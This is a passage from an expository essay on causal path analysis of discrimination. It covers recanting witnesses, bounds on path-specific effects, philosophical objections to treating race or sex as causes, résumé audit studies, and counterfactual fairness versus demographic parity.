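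Even in a linear model, regressing the committee's rating on race and preparation does not isolate the suspect path, although it holds preparation fixed. If U_E and U_M have equal variance, the coefficient on race is about 0.30 instead of 0.5, because leaving E out of the regression makes it a hidden common cause of preparation and the test score. An analyst should instead estimate the coefficient on each arrow and multiply them. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) uses the graph to determine when a single regression coefficient in a linear model has a causal meaning.

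### Choosing sets of paths that avoid a witness

An analyst can avoid assuming anything about the form of the equations by restricting which mediators may count as permitted. Okanović and colleagues treat a path as permitted if it passes through at least one permitted variable. They require the set of permitted variables, B, to be backward closed, meaning that if a variable is in B, so is each of its direct causes that A influences.

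In their example, sex influences education, employment and salary. Education influences employment and salary, and employment influences salary. Permitting education alone meets the condition, but permitting employment alone does not. Education would then be a recanting witness, because the path from sex through education and employment to salary would be permitted while the path from sex through education directly to salary would not.

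Backward closure prevents this because every variable on a causal path from A to a permitted variable is also permitted. The first variable after A on a permitted path is therefore permitted, and so is every other path that starts with the same arrow.

In the admissions graph, this solution has a serious drawback. Permitting preparation means permitting opportunities too, which also permits the suspect path because it passes through opportunities. Every closed set that includes a mediator contains E. The analyst can therefore separate only the committee's direct response to race from everything else, which is the coarse split we started with. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Okanović and colleagues note that stronger assumptions may identify the effects without it.

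More detailed records can sometimes remove the witness. Suppose "opportunities" consist of test coaching, which affects only the score, and schooling, which affects only preparation. Recording them separately gives each path its own arrow out of race, and the suspect effect can be computed as long as coaching and schooling do not influence each other or share a hidden cause. If schooling also affects the score directly, it becomes a witness and the effect can no longer be computed.

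Mathematical preparation is also a witness, which is why it could make the mediation formula fail at Berkeley. The natural indirect effect through department includes the path from sex through preparation and department to admission, but not the path from sex through preparation directly to admission.

If the records include preparation, though, an analyst could still separate three parts:

- the direct effect of sex on admission,
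- the effect through preparation, by whichever route,
- the effect of sex on the choice of department among equally prepared applicants.

The last of these has the form that *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) treats. Write p for preparation, and suppose that there is overlap, that no common causes are hidden and that cross-world independence holds. The admission rate after the change is then

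Σ E(Y | a₀, m, p) × P(m | a₁, p) × P(p | a₀)

Suppose women keep their own preparation and committees still treat them as women, but they choose departments as equally prepared men do. Preparation then takes the same value along every path.

When some common causes are hidden, *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses recorded variables that reflect them imperfectly. Statisticians call these variables proxies, though here they stand in for a hidden cause, not a protected attribute. The approach replaces the assumption that no common causes are hidden with assumptions about how the proxies relate to the hidden causes.

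### Using a random person's opportunities

Le and colleagues examine another remedy, which Iván Díaz introduced in 2023. It changes the question by replacing the witness on one of the conflicting paths with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the values that the witness takes among similar people. In the admissions graph, an applicant's score would depend on their own opportunities under a₁, while their preparation would depend on the opportunities of a randomly chosen person under a₀. No one then needs to have two levels of opportunity at once, and ordinary records are enough to calculate the effect if the background factors are independent.

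The answer can differ from the effect on actual people, as the three types of applicant show. The table uses the original rule for scores and changes the suspect path first.

| Effect on admission, in points | Reversal model | No-loss model | With twins, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect path | +33 | +17 | +11 |
| Accepted path, changed afterwards | −17 | 0 | +6 |
| Total | +17 | +17 | +17 |

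In the reversal model, the change along the accepted path lowers admissions because applicants of type 1 already have poor opportunities when they lose their strong preparation. The method with twins gives a gain of 6 points instead.

The two kinds of effect are equal under the linearity condition described above, and they have the same sign if a path works in the same direction for everyone. Le and colleagues simulated non-linear cases in which a path's direction varies from person to person. In four scenarios with a continuous mediator, the two methods ranked the paths differently in 38 to 60 percent of the settings. They gave different signs for the effect through the witness alone in 8 to 28 percent of the settings, and for the effect through witness and mediator in 18 to 37 percent.

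These percentages do not predict how often an audit would go wrong, because the settings did not come from any real application. In one scenario, the differences behind the conflicting signs were usually under 5 points. Disagreement became more common as the witness's values under a₀ and a₁ became more negatively correlated, which is more worrying because data cannot reveal that correlation. The method also produces a remainder term that measures how far the separate effects fall short of the total. Its size did not predict disagreement in the simulations, and in the table above it is exactly zero even though the effects are wrong.

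### Reporting a range

An analyst can also keep the original question and report every answer that fits the data. For the three types of applicant, the records show how common good opportunities are in each group. Given those figures, the share of people who would have poor opportunities in both groups could be anything from zero to a third. The effect along the suspect path is therefore between 17 and 33 points, so it is clearly positive, though the estimate is imprecise.

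*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turns this reasoning into a general method for variables with a limited number of values. If opportunities are either good or poor, a person's opportunities can depend on race in only four ways: they are good in both groups, in neither, only in a₀ or only in a₁. Each of the other variables has a similar list of possible responses. The observed frequencies limit how common each combination of responses can be, and linear programming finds the smallest and largest effects within those limits. No narrower range is possible without assumptions beyond the graph.

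The width of the range depends mostly on whether there is a hidden common cause. In simulated data with a witness but no hidden common cause, the true effect was 17.9 points and the method gave a range of 17.7 to 18.4. An earlier method gave −26 to 27. Wu and colleagues then simulated variables with a hidden common cause and calculated the effect for four kinds of people, and each range was 100 points wide. One ran from −45 to 55, which is consistent with strong discrimination in either direction.

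They also used the Adult census records, this time to bound the effect along all paths for people with a given age, education and marital status. With a tolerance of 10 points, the bounds placed the effect above the tolerance in four of eight groups and within it in one. The bounds were inconclusive for the other three.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) applied a related method to COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, and allowed for hidden common causes. The figures are changes in the chance of a score above 5 on a scale of 1 to 10.

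| Change | Path | 95 percent interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From under 30 to over 30 | Through prior offences | +5 to +24 |
| From under 30 to over 30 | Direct | −0.4 to +10 |
| From female to male | All indirect paths | −6 to +17 |
| From any other race to African American | Spurious | +23 to +28 |

The data determine the direction of the effect of age through prior offences, but not that of the indirect effect of sex. The intervals are narrower than worst-case ranges would be, because the method samples models that fit the data and reports only the middle 95 percent of the results. The intervals therefore depend partly on the probability the method assigns to each model before using the data.

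The precise figure for race depends even more on the graph. Rho and colleagues combined a discovery algorithm with background knowledge and obtained a graph with no causal path from race to the score, so the whole gap had to be spurious. In Plečko and Bareinboim's model of the same software, race may influence prior offences, so part of the gap could be indirect. The interval of 23 to 28 points does not account for uncertainty about whether race has that influence.

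Instead of allowing for hidden causes of any strength, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, limit their strength in a sensitivity analysis. It compares how common a hidden factor u is among people with attribute a and among everyone with the same recorded background z. A sensitivity parameter Γ, which is at least 1, limits the ratio:

1/((1 − Γ) × p + Γ) ≤ P(u | a, z)/P(u | z) ≤ 1/((1 − 1/Γ) × p + 1/Γ)

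where p is the share of people with background z who have attribute a. If Γ = 1, the ratio must be 1 and the factor causes no spurious association. If half of the people have the attribute, Γ = 2 allows ratios from 0.67 to 1.33. In the earlier example of religion and regional schools, 80 percent of the members of the religion came from the favoured region, compared with 50 percent of all applicants, which is a ratio of 1.6. An auditor with no record of region would have to set Γ to at least 4 to allow for it.

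Schröder and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated data with a hidden common cause of the attribute and the outcome. For an ordinary predictor, the bounds put the direct effect between 0.06 and 0.14 and the indirect effect between −0.25 and −0.14, so the signs of both were clear despite the hidden cause. The bounds contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough, and the data do not determine how large that is. An auditor can raise Γ until the range includes zero, then ask domain experts whether a hidden cause could be that strong.

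Ranges are also necessary for questions about individuals, even when the average effect is known exactly. Suppose a company would hire 50 percent of applicants both before and after a change along the suspect paths. The average effect is zero, but the change could harm nobody, or half of the applicants could lose jobs to the other half. Chikahara and colleagues prove that the share of people whose result changes is at most twice what it would be if the results before and after the change were independent. In this example that limit is 100 percent, so it excludes neither possibility.

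*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) uses people's recorded characteristics to tighten the limits on the share harmed. If half of the applicants have a certain qualification, and the company hires 95 percent of them and 5 percent of the rest both before and after the change, the change can harm at most 5 percent of each group, which lowers the upper limit from 50 percent of applicants to 5 percent.

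## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

The direct effect at Berkeley depends on imagining that a committee treats a woman as a man while she still applies to the department she chose as a woman. Every calculation along paths likewise assumes that A can change while the variables drawn as its effects stay the same. Hidden common causes can keep the data from revealing an effect, but if this assumption fails, there is no effect to reveal.

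A structural causal model assumes that each equation represents a separate mechanism, so an intervention can replace one equation and leave the others unchanged. Philosophers call this property modularity. The invented university has it, because one could rewrite the committees' rule without changing how applicants choose between science and the humanities. Critics doubt that race and sex behave this way in the real world. Some point out that nobody can manipulate a person's race or sex. Others argue that the features a graph shows as effects of race or sex are part of what race and sex are.

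### Attributes that nobody can manipulate

The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only something that could be a treatment in an experiment can be a cause, a view summarized by the slogan "no causation without manipulation". A patient can take a drug or a placebo and remain the same patient. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, quotes Holland's reason for excluding attributes, which is that a unit whose attribute changed would "no longer be the same unit". On this view, someone who says that race caused a rejection is reporting only an association between race and rejection across many people.

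Timing is another difficulty, because a treatment should begin at a definite moment without changing anything before it. Kohler-Hausmann asks how many people would have taken the Washington Metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017 instead of Donald Trump. A Clinton inauguration would have required a different election, so we can't change the inauguration without changing earlier events. Likewise, if a 23-year-old man had been of a different race, he would have had a different childhood and probably a different education. Nearly everything an analyst might want to hold constant about him happened after he acquired his race.

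Holland's objection is weak if it is about what experimenters can do in practice. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but everyone understands what such an experiment would look like, and smoking still causes cancer. The real problem, according to Weinberger (2023) in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, is that asking whether a person's race caused an outcome or is merely evidence for it requires us to think of race as varying independently of the person's other properties. If moving someone to another group meant changing everything about them, the question would make no sense.

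Weinberger adds that in many cases there are too many possible interventions. One could alter a fetus's genes, change an adult's appearance, change what an employer believes, or move the person to a society without racial inequality. These interventions would have different effects, and "the effect of race" does not specify which one is meant. A woman whom an employer turned down last week is not asking whether she would have got the job after a whole life as a member of another race, in which she might never have applied. Anyone who writes do(A = a) therefore has to specify which intervention they mean.

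### When the effects are part of the attribute

The other objection is harder to answer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs confuse causing something with constituting it. When a rock breaks a window, the impact comes first and the break follows, whereas hydrogen and oxygen atoms, bonded together, are the water molecule. Removing one hydrogen leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties, rather than water with one part set to zero.

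Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. An arrow from A to M is accurate only if A and M are distinct things, and one could alter the mechanism linking them without altering the other mechanisms in the model.
2. Race and sex are social categories. Norms, expectations and patterns of life make them what they are.
3. Some variables that graphs show as effects of A, such as career aims and choice of department, belong to those patterns.
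4. Changing the features that constitute a category can change the category itself, along with its effects.
5. The arrows from A to those variables are therefore inaccurate, and the direct and indirect effects calculated from them do not measure separate mechanisms.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's most detailed example is Catholicism, because people readily accept that a religion consists of beliefs and practices. To study how being Catholic affects an outcome such as getting a job, an analyst might draw arrows from "Catholic" to belief in the resurrection, belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass, and from each of these to the outcome. The arrows from "Catholic" could just as well point the other way, since it is unclear whether the beliefs make someone Catholic or being Catholic produces the beliefs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think both graphs are wrong, because neither the religion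 nor its beliefs would be what they are without the other.

Modularity would then allow the analyst to replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for every Catholic. In the model, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and have the same effects on infant baptism, belief in papal infallibility and job offers. But a religion whose members all did this would no longer be the Catholicism we know, and today's data would be a poor guide to how employers would treat them.

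Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that many Catholics skip Mass, and imagine one called Clara, who rejects Pope Francis and has not been to Mass since she was six. An experimenter could describe Clara to an employer and record the response. But Clara's absence from Mass is a fact about one person, and the Mass remains part of what people understand by "Catholic". The employer would still be responding to a member of that religion, so the experiment would not isolate an effect of being Catholic with the Mass taken out.

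Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to Berkeley. The arrow from sex to department depends on the social fact that people think of mathematics as a subject for men. They argue that this fact is part of what sex means in our society. A graph that treats it as a later effect of sex reduces sex to a bodily trait like shoe size, and then cannot explain why discrimination by sex is worse than discrimination by shoe size.

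The argument depends mostly on the third step, which needs a separate defence for each variable. They concede that papal infallibility may not be part of what makes Catholicism what it is, but they claim that if it is part of it, it is not modular.

Hu has gone further and argued that causal structure in this area depends on normative facts. Leavitt's *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) describes this line of work as holding that nobody can study the effects of race without also asking what is just. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that shows why someone might think so. A man and a woman with equivalent résumés go to the same job interview, both wearing skirts and makeup. Although only their gender seems to differ, the employer does not see two candidates who are otherwise alike, because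 the woman is following a norm of dress and the man is breaking one.

The United States Supreme Court faced a similar choice in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), after an employer fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Both sides changed the employee's sex, but the majority held his attraction to men fixed, while the dissenters held his attraction to the same sex fixed. The right comparison depends on what one thinks sex includes and why the law protects it.

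### Changing the name on a résumé

Researchers who study hiring can change the name on a résumé instead of changing anyone's race. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than it helped those with Black-sounding names.

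According to Weinberger, they chose the names by starting with birth records and then surveying people about which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, for example, because respondents did not identify these names as Black, even though birth records showed that they were disproportionately given to Black children.

The main participants in the dispute accept that audit studies like this one can reveal discrimination. They disagree about what the experimenters changed.

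James Greiner and Donald Rubin argued in 2011 that these experiments changed the employer's perception of race. On this view, the employer is the unit that receives the treatment, and the treatment occurs when the employer first perceives the applicant's race. This deals with both earlier difficulties. An employer can read either name and remain the same employer, and the applicant's schooling comes before the treatment, so an analyst can hold it constant. Gaebler and colleagues' study of prosecutors, described earlier, uses the same approach.

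Greiner and Rubin's solution covers only what the decision-maker does. Weinberger points out that perception cannot simply replace race in a causal graph, because an employer's perception today did not influence the qualifications an applicant earned years ago. In a path calculation, the solution therefore supports the arrow from A to the decision Y, but not the arrow from A to the qualifications M.

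Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that even the arrow from A to Y is less clear than it looks. Perceiving someone's race involves more than registering skin colour, and it affects how people interpret other information about that person. In one experiment they cite, people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the man who pushed was Black. Other studies have found that Black-sounding names bring to mind beliefs about social class and criminal records. If such beliefs are part of perceiving race, a researcher who controls for class and criminal record removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

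Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of two people, one Black and one white, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the clean record is surprising for the Black person and ordinary for the white one. Now suppose police arrested both in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor would expect that location for the Black person but not for the white one. Giving the two files the same arrest record or location therefore makes them differ in how unusual that fact is for someone of that person's race.

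Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white people with similar files at similar rates, and took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that drawing a conclusion about discrimination from this requires a further premise, that prosecutors ought to treat identical files identically whatever the records mean in light of race. They are right that this premise is a moral one. But whether a prosecutor would have decided differently if the same file had listed another race is still a question with a definite answer. An experiment could answer it by randomly assigning the race listed in each file. Gaebler and colleagues had to estimate the answer from existing arrest records, and they acknowledge that factors missing from the records could distort the estimate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument limits what readers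 may conclude about discrimination from even an accurate estimate.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", whose components include names, dialects and neighbourhoods. This view accepts that race is a social construction and lets experimenters change one component at a time. Weinberger objects that it does not explain why the names in the 2004 study had to be chosen so carefully. The experimenters needed names from which employers could infer race, which makes a name a stand-in for race rather than a component of it. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the metaphor assumes the rest of the bundle stays the same when one stick changes. If the effects of race depend on how its components fit together, changing one may alter what the others do, and the effects of single components need not add up to the effect of race.

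Weinberger proposes that the experimenters changed a signal of race. They gave a Black applicant a name that the applicant would plausibly have had if white, and left the qualifications unchanged. The result is a path-specific effect of race on callbacks through the name. An ordinary intervention on the name would break its link with race, so the name would carry no information about race. The experiment works because names still track race outside it, so employers continue to treat them as signals of race.

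In Weinberger's view, race can be a social construction without being identical to its signals, much as a painting's authenticity differs from its label. The high value of originals is a social convention, but being authentic is not the same as being labeled authentic. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to find out how authenticity affects a painting's price, but a seller could list an original as a forgery and see what people bid. Weinberger's account also fits studies in which nobody edits a file. One compared the drivers whom police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, when darkness hid the signals of a driver's race from officers.

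The method fails when there are too many signals to list. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a re-enactment in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This does not rule out that Clinton's gender hurt her, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman. A fair test would have to change the smile, then perhaps the tone of voice, and so on with no obvious place to stop. Weinberger accepts that in such cases the claim that gender influenced the audience has no clear causal meaning.

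Mossé and colleagues object instead that if names, schools and neighbourhoods are all signals of race, race itself can be little more than appearance and ancestry. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann start from a richer theory of race, and treating these features as signals seems to mean rejecting that theory without answering the argument built on it.

### Race at a higher level of description

Mossé and colleagues accept the richer theory for the sake of argument but reject the assumption that all the relevant variables must appear in one model at one level of detail. They explain the alternative with a bird trained to peck at anything red. In one model, the bird pecks because an object is crimson, and in another, because it is red. An object can't be changed from red to blue while staying crimson, so a single model with both variables would not be modular, but two separate models can each be modular.

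An alignment is a function that links the two models by assigning a value in the simpler one to each value in the detailed one. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if one gets the same result by intervening in the detailed model and then translating the outcome as by translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the simpler model. For the bird, this requires

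P(peck | do(crimson)) = P(peck | do(scarlet)) = P(peck | do(red))

and the same for the shades of blue. If the bird pecked at crimson objects but not at scarlet ones, the alignment would fail the test, and "red" would be too coarse a description of what the bird responds to.

In the same way, race can be a high-level variable that summarizes appearance, ancestry, name, education and whatever else a theory of race includes. Race causes an outcome if changing these features enough to change a person's race changes the outcome. An audit study then depends on an equation:

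P(callback | do(race₁)) − P(callback | do(race₂)) = P(callback | do(résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(résumé₂))

The two résumés differ only in the name, and each stands for the race most common among the people who could have sent it.

The equation holds only if the alignment is consistent, which is a strong requirement. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" changes the race that a résumé suggests, and replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, often does too. Employers may respond differently to the two changes. Race then has no single effect, and the analyst has to decide how to combine several. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency but say that how close the approximation must be is partly a normative question. They also leave open whether any plausible alignment would be even approximately consistent in different settings.

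A résumé can also be unrepresentative. People called Jamal who have the same education and work history as a typical Greg may be few and unlike most people called Jamal. Comparing them with Greg can still reveal discrimination, but only if there is reason to think these particular people deserve equal treatment. Mossé and colleagues offer a framework in which researchers can state and debate both that assumption and the consistency of the alignment, but they do not defend either.

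The solution limits path analysis. If education partly constitutes race, the two belong in separate models, and neither model has an arrow from race to education. An analyst can then say that race caused a rejection but cannot divide that effect into a part that went through education and a part that did not. The detailed model still allows paths between features, so an analyst could compare how much the name and the university each contributed to the rejection. But those would be effects of the name and the university, and someone would have to decide how much of each counts as an effect of race.

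### One experiment, two effects of ethnicity

Many of these replies assume, as the objection does, that estimating an effect of race requires holding everything else equal. Leavitt disputes this with an example from France. An experiment there compared job applicants of Senegalese origin whose résumés suggested that they were either Muslim or Christian, and fewer employers responded positively to the Muslim applicants. Holding origin fixed isolates the effect of religion, but the French public debate is about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the experiment included neither group.

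Let ȳ(a, v) be the average response of decision-makers to a file that gives the attribute as a and the other features as v. Leavitt defines a family of effects with two extremes:

All-else-equal effect = Σᵥ [ȳ(a₁, v) − ȳ(a₀, v)] × ρ(v)

Within-race effect = Σᵥ ȳ(a₁, v) × q₁(v) − Σᵥ ȳ(a₀, v) × q₀(v)

The all-else-equal effect weights the other features by one distribution, ρ, for both groups. The within-race effect weights them by each group's own distribution, q₁ or q₀, so it compares typical members of one group with typical members of the other. Mixed effects hold some features equal and let the rest vary. For example, a study of police force might compare civilians who are equally likely to carry a weapon openly, but let their clothes and neighbourhoods differ as they usually do.

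The researcher chooses the weights, and one randomized experiment can estimate every effect in the family, as long as it randomly assigns some decision-makers to see each relevant combination of features. Leavitt proves that an unbiased estimate does not require giving both races the same mix of other features, though many experimenters do so because they believe it removes confounding. When researchers take their weights from the design, as most do, using the same mix means that they estimate the all-else-equal effect.

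Leavitt then reanalyzes an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024) on whether Hispanic voters favour a candidate of their own ethnic group, which political scientists call coethnic preference. Hispanic adults from a national sample each listened to a campaign speech by a fictional state representative. A written introduction described him as either Josh Martin, who is White, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. One voice actor recorded every version. Participants rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined voting intention, trust, liking and feeling represented.

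The main comparison uses only the speeches with some Spanish. Its weights come from candidates for the US House of Representatives who broadcast advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. Of the 49 Anglo candidates, 96 percent spoke Spanish with an American accent, while 83 percent of the 77 Hispanic candidates spoke it with a native accent.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
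| Average rating of Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Weights for Anglo candidate | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Weights for Hispanic candidate | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Common weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With each group's own weights, the Hispanic candidate averages 0.60 and the Anglo candidate 0.50. The within-race effect is therefore 0.10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15), which shows coethnic preference by this definition. With the common weights, the all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (interval −0.05 to 0.03), so the same experiment shows no coethnic preference by this second definition.

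Participants rated the native accent favorably, and just as favorably when Josh Martin spoke with it. If we treat accent as a mediator and apply the mediation formula, the direct effect of ethnicity is about zero and accent accounts for the whole 0.10 difference. A reader who considers a native accent part of being Hispanic can call this coethnic preference, while another can call it a preference for native-sounding Spanish, even though they agree on every number in the table.

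The finding of no preference also depends on leaving out the English speeches, because an all-else-equal effect that gave them substantial weight would have been positive. Among participants whose perception of the candidate's ethnicity changed with the name and label, the candidate speaking English scored 0.14 higher when presented as Hispanic (interval 0.08 to 0.20). The name and label shifted perceived ethnicity by 86 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 0.12 between the two English versions.

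Participants judged the candidate's ethnicity partly by how he spoke, which an all-else-equal comparison holds fixed. This supports Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account of perception. Although the introduction stated the candidate's race, 35 percent of participants who heard Josh Martin speak Spanish with a native accent thought he was Hispanic, compared with 8 percent of those who heard him speak English. When Josué Martínez spoke Spanish with an American accent, 35 percent thought he was White, compared with 6 percent when he spoke English.

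Leavitt's approach requires that any category can be paired with any set of other features. For race, the justification is that membership depends on real or presumed descent, which stays the same when someone moves house or changes their accent. On some theories of race, however, a person's social position is part of what makes them Black or white. Leavitt means the framework to cover religion too, but this is even harder to justify, because a file describing a Catholic with no Catholic ancestors, beliefs or practices may not describe a Catholic at all.

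The within-race effect also includes differences that the attribute did not cause. In the earlier example of religion, region and field of study, most of the 33-point gap in admissions came from the regions where applicants grew up. If the committee's files list all three features, the all-else-equal effect is the direct effect of 5 points, and the within-group effect is all 33. A mixed effect that holds region fixed is 9 points, because it adds the 4 points that come from religion's effect on whether applicants choose science. Each number correctly describes how the committee responds to one set of files compared with another. But religion changes an applicant's own chances by only 9 points, because it did not influence where anyone grew up.

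### Which objections count against path analysis

To answer Holland's objection, an analyst must describe the intended change. Résumé experiments do this for the arrow from A to Y. An indirect effect needs a different description, because editing an application cannot show which department a woman would have chosen as a man. The analyst might mean that her parents raised her as a boy, or that she grew up where nobody thought of engineering as men's work. These changes could lead to different choices, and so to different indirect effects. The formula uses the departments that men actually chose, so it answers one version of the question only if those men's choices are a good guide to what the women would have chosen.

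Hu's claim about normative facts is mostly a demand of the same kind. Leavitt replies that moral judgements can determine which effect to study, but that estimating the chosen effect is not a moral matter. The campaign experiment supports this, since people with opposite views of ethnicity can calculate both effects from the same table. Leavitt's reply is less complete where people disagree about which variables are distinct enough to appear in a graph, though each side can still draw its own graph and defend it. Hu's claim is a valid objection to anyone who presents a number as "the effect of race" and says that the method alone selected it.

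The constitution objection calls for a distinction between events in a person's life and the social meaning of sex. A woman's application to the English department in 1973 was an event in her life, separate from the common idea that English is a subject for women. We can ask what the committee would have done with the same application under a man's name, just as we can ask how an employer would treat Clara. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not deny that such questions have answers, only that the answers isolate sex from its social meaning. An analyst can accept that by reporting what changed and what stayed the same.

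The objection does undermine the calculation in two situations, though. One is the kind the debate re-enactment illustrates, where the audience interprets every gesture in light of gender. There is then no fixed set of mediators to hold constant, so the direct effect has no definite value.

The other is a prediction about a change large enough to alter the category. According to the earlier calculation, 51.6 percent of women would have got into the six Berkeley departments if they had applied where men did and the committees had still treated them as women. It is reasonable to assume that one woman applying elsewhere would not have changed how the committees judged women. But if women had applied to mathematics and engineering in the same numbers as men for years, people might have stopped thinking of these as men's subjects, and the committees might have judged women differently. Replacing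 the equation for M would then have changed the equation for Y, which violates modularity even on the view that sex is purely biological.

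## Which channels count as legitimate

A causal model lists the paths from the protected attribute to the decision and, where its assumptions hold, gives the size of the effect along each. It does not show which paths are acceptable. In the earlier example of a physically demanding job, 5 points of the 29-point gap in hiring came directly from sex, 20 through the strength test and 4 through having children. Counting 9 of those points as discrimination also required a judgement that strength is a proper ground for the decision and having children is not.

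### Rules for labelling paths

Four rules could guide such judgements. Counterfactual fairness, the strictest, allows A no influence on the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues describe two milder ones. Their skeptic viewpoint rules out every path except those through a resolving variable, which is one that A influences in an accepted way. Their benevolent viewpoint allows every path except those through a proxy. The fourth rule is to judge each path separately, with no default. The table applies all four to the hiring example.

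| Rule | Labels chosen | Objectionable part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every path is wrong | None needed | 29 points |
| Wrong unless resolved | Strength is resolving | 9 points |
| Allowed unless through a proxy | Having children is a proxy | 4 points |
| Each path judged separately | Only the direct path is wrong | 5 points |

The estimated effects are the same in every row.

The third row omits the 5 direct points because the arrow from sex to the decision passes through no proxy. Taken literally, the benevolent rule would let an employer openly prefer men. This problem does not arise in Kilbertus and colleagues' example of proxy discrimination, where the predictor uses a proxy and one other feature but not the protected attribute itself. Human employers can usually see an applicant's sex, so a rule for them must also ban the direct path. With that ban, the total is 9 points, the same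 as under the skeptic rule.

The two defaults agree here only because both mediators have labels. Suppose the employer also favours applicants who played team sports, which more of the men did, and nobody has considered whether that is a proper reason to hire someone. The skeptic rule counts this path as discrimination until someone defends it, while the benevolent rule allows it until someone objects. The choice of default matters most for automated systems with hundreds of inputs, because few people will have thought about most of those inputs.

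The defaults also conflict over a path that contains both a proxy and a resolving variable. In *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022) take the same position as the skeptic rule here. They call a mediator "explaining" if it can justify a difference, and hold that one explaining variable anywhere on a path makes the whole path legitimate. Under the benevolent rule, the proxy would make the same path illegitimate.

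Judging each path separately avoids these conflicts, but Kilbertus and colleagues call it "tedious in practice". If ten mediators stand in a fixed order and each influences all the later ones, 1,024 paths lead from A to the decision. Labelling the variables instead takes ten judgements, but some opinions about paths can't be expressed that way, as in the admissions test example below.

### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

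Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the strictest rule in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A score R is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with attribute a₀ and recorded features x, and for every possible score r,

P(R(a₁) = r | A = a₀, X = x) = P(R(a₀) = r | A = a₀, X = x)

R(a₁) is the score the person would get if an intervention set A to a₁ and their features changed accordingly. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group buy more red cars for other reasons and drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge members of this group. To be counterfactually fair, the insurer has to treat a red car as weaker evidence of aggressive driving when the owner belongs to the group. The fair price then depends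 directly on race, and this direct effect cancels the effect through the colour of the car. The rule therefore forbids a total effect of A on any person's score, but allows effects along individual paths if they cancel out.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2023) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, the older statistical criterion of equal rates across groups. They claimed that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva, who helped propose counterfactual fairness, rejected the equivalence in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity* (2024).

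The first claim holds if A shares no common cause with the other variables and selection has not distorted the sample. Both groups then have the same mix of background factors. If changing A would not change anyone's chances, the two groups must receive the same scores. The claim can fail without these conditions, as in the earlier example of religion and regional schools. Changing an applicant's religion would not have changed the decision, so the university was counterfactually fair, but the admission rates of the two religious groups differed by 24 points.

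The converse fails too. The university that admitted 55 percent of each sex satisfied demographic parity, although its admission rate for men was 14 percentage points lower than for women in every department. Women who applied to science had a 90 percent chance of admission, but would have had a 76 percent chance as men. Women who applied to the humanities had a 20 percent chance, but would have had a 34 percent chance as men, because some of them would have chosen science. The university could replace this procedure with a counterfactually fair one, as the second claim suggests, but that does not make the existing procedure fair.

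Silva is therefore right about the definitions, but Rosenblatt and Witter have a point in practice, because many applied models assume that nothing influences both A and the other variables. Under that assumption, counterfactual fairness requires equal rates. It would have required Berkeley to admit men and women at the same overall rate whatever departments they applied to, and few people who accept department as a ground for admission would want that.

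### What makes a variable a proxy

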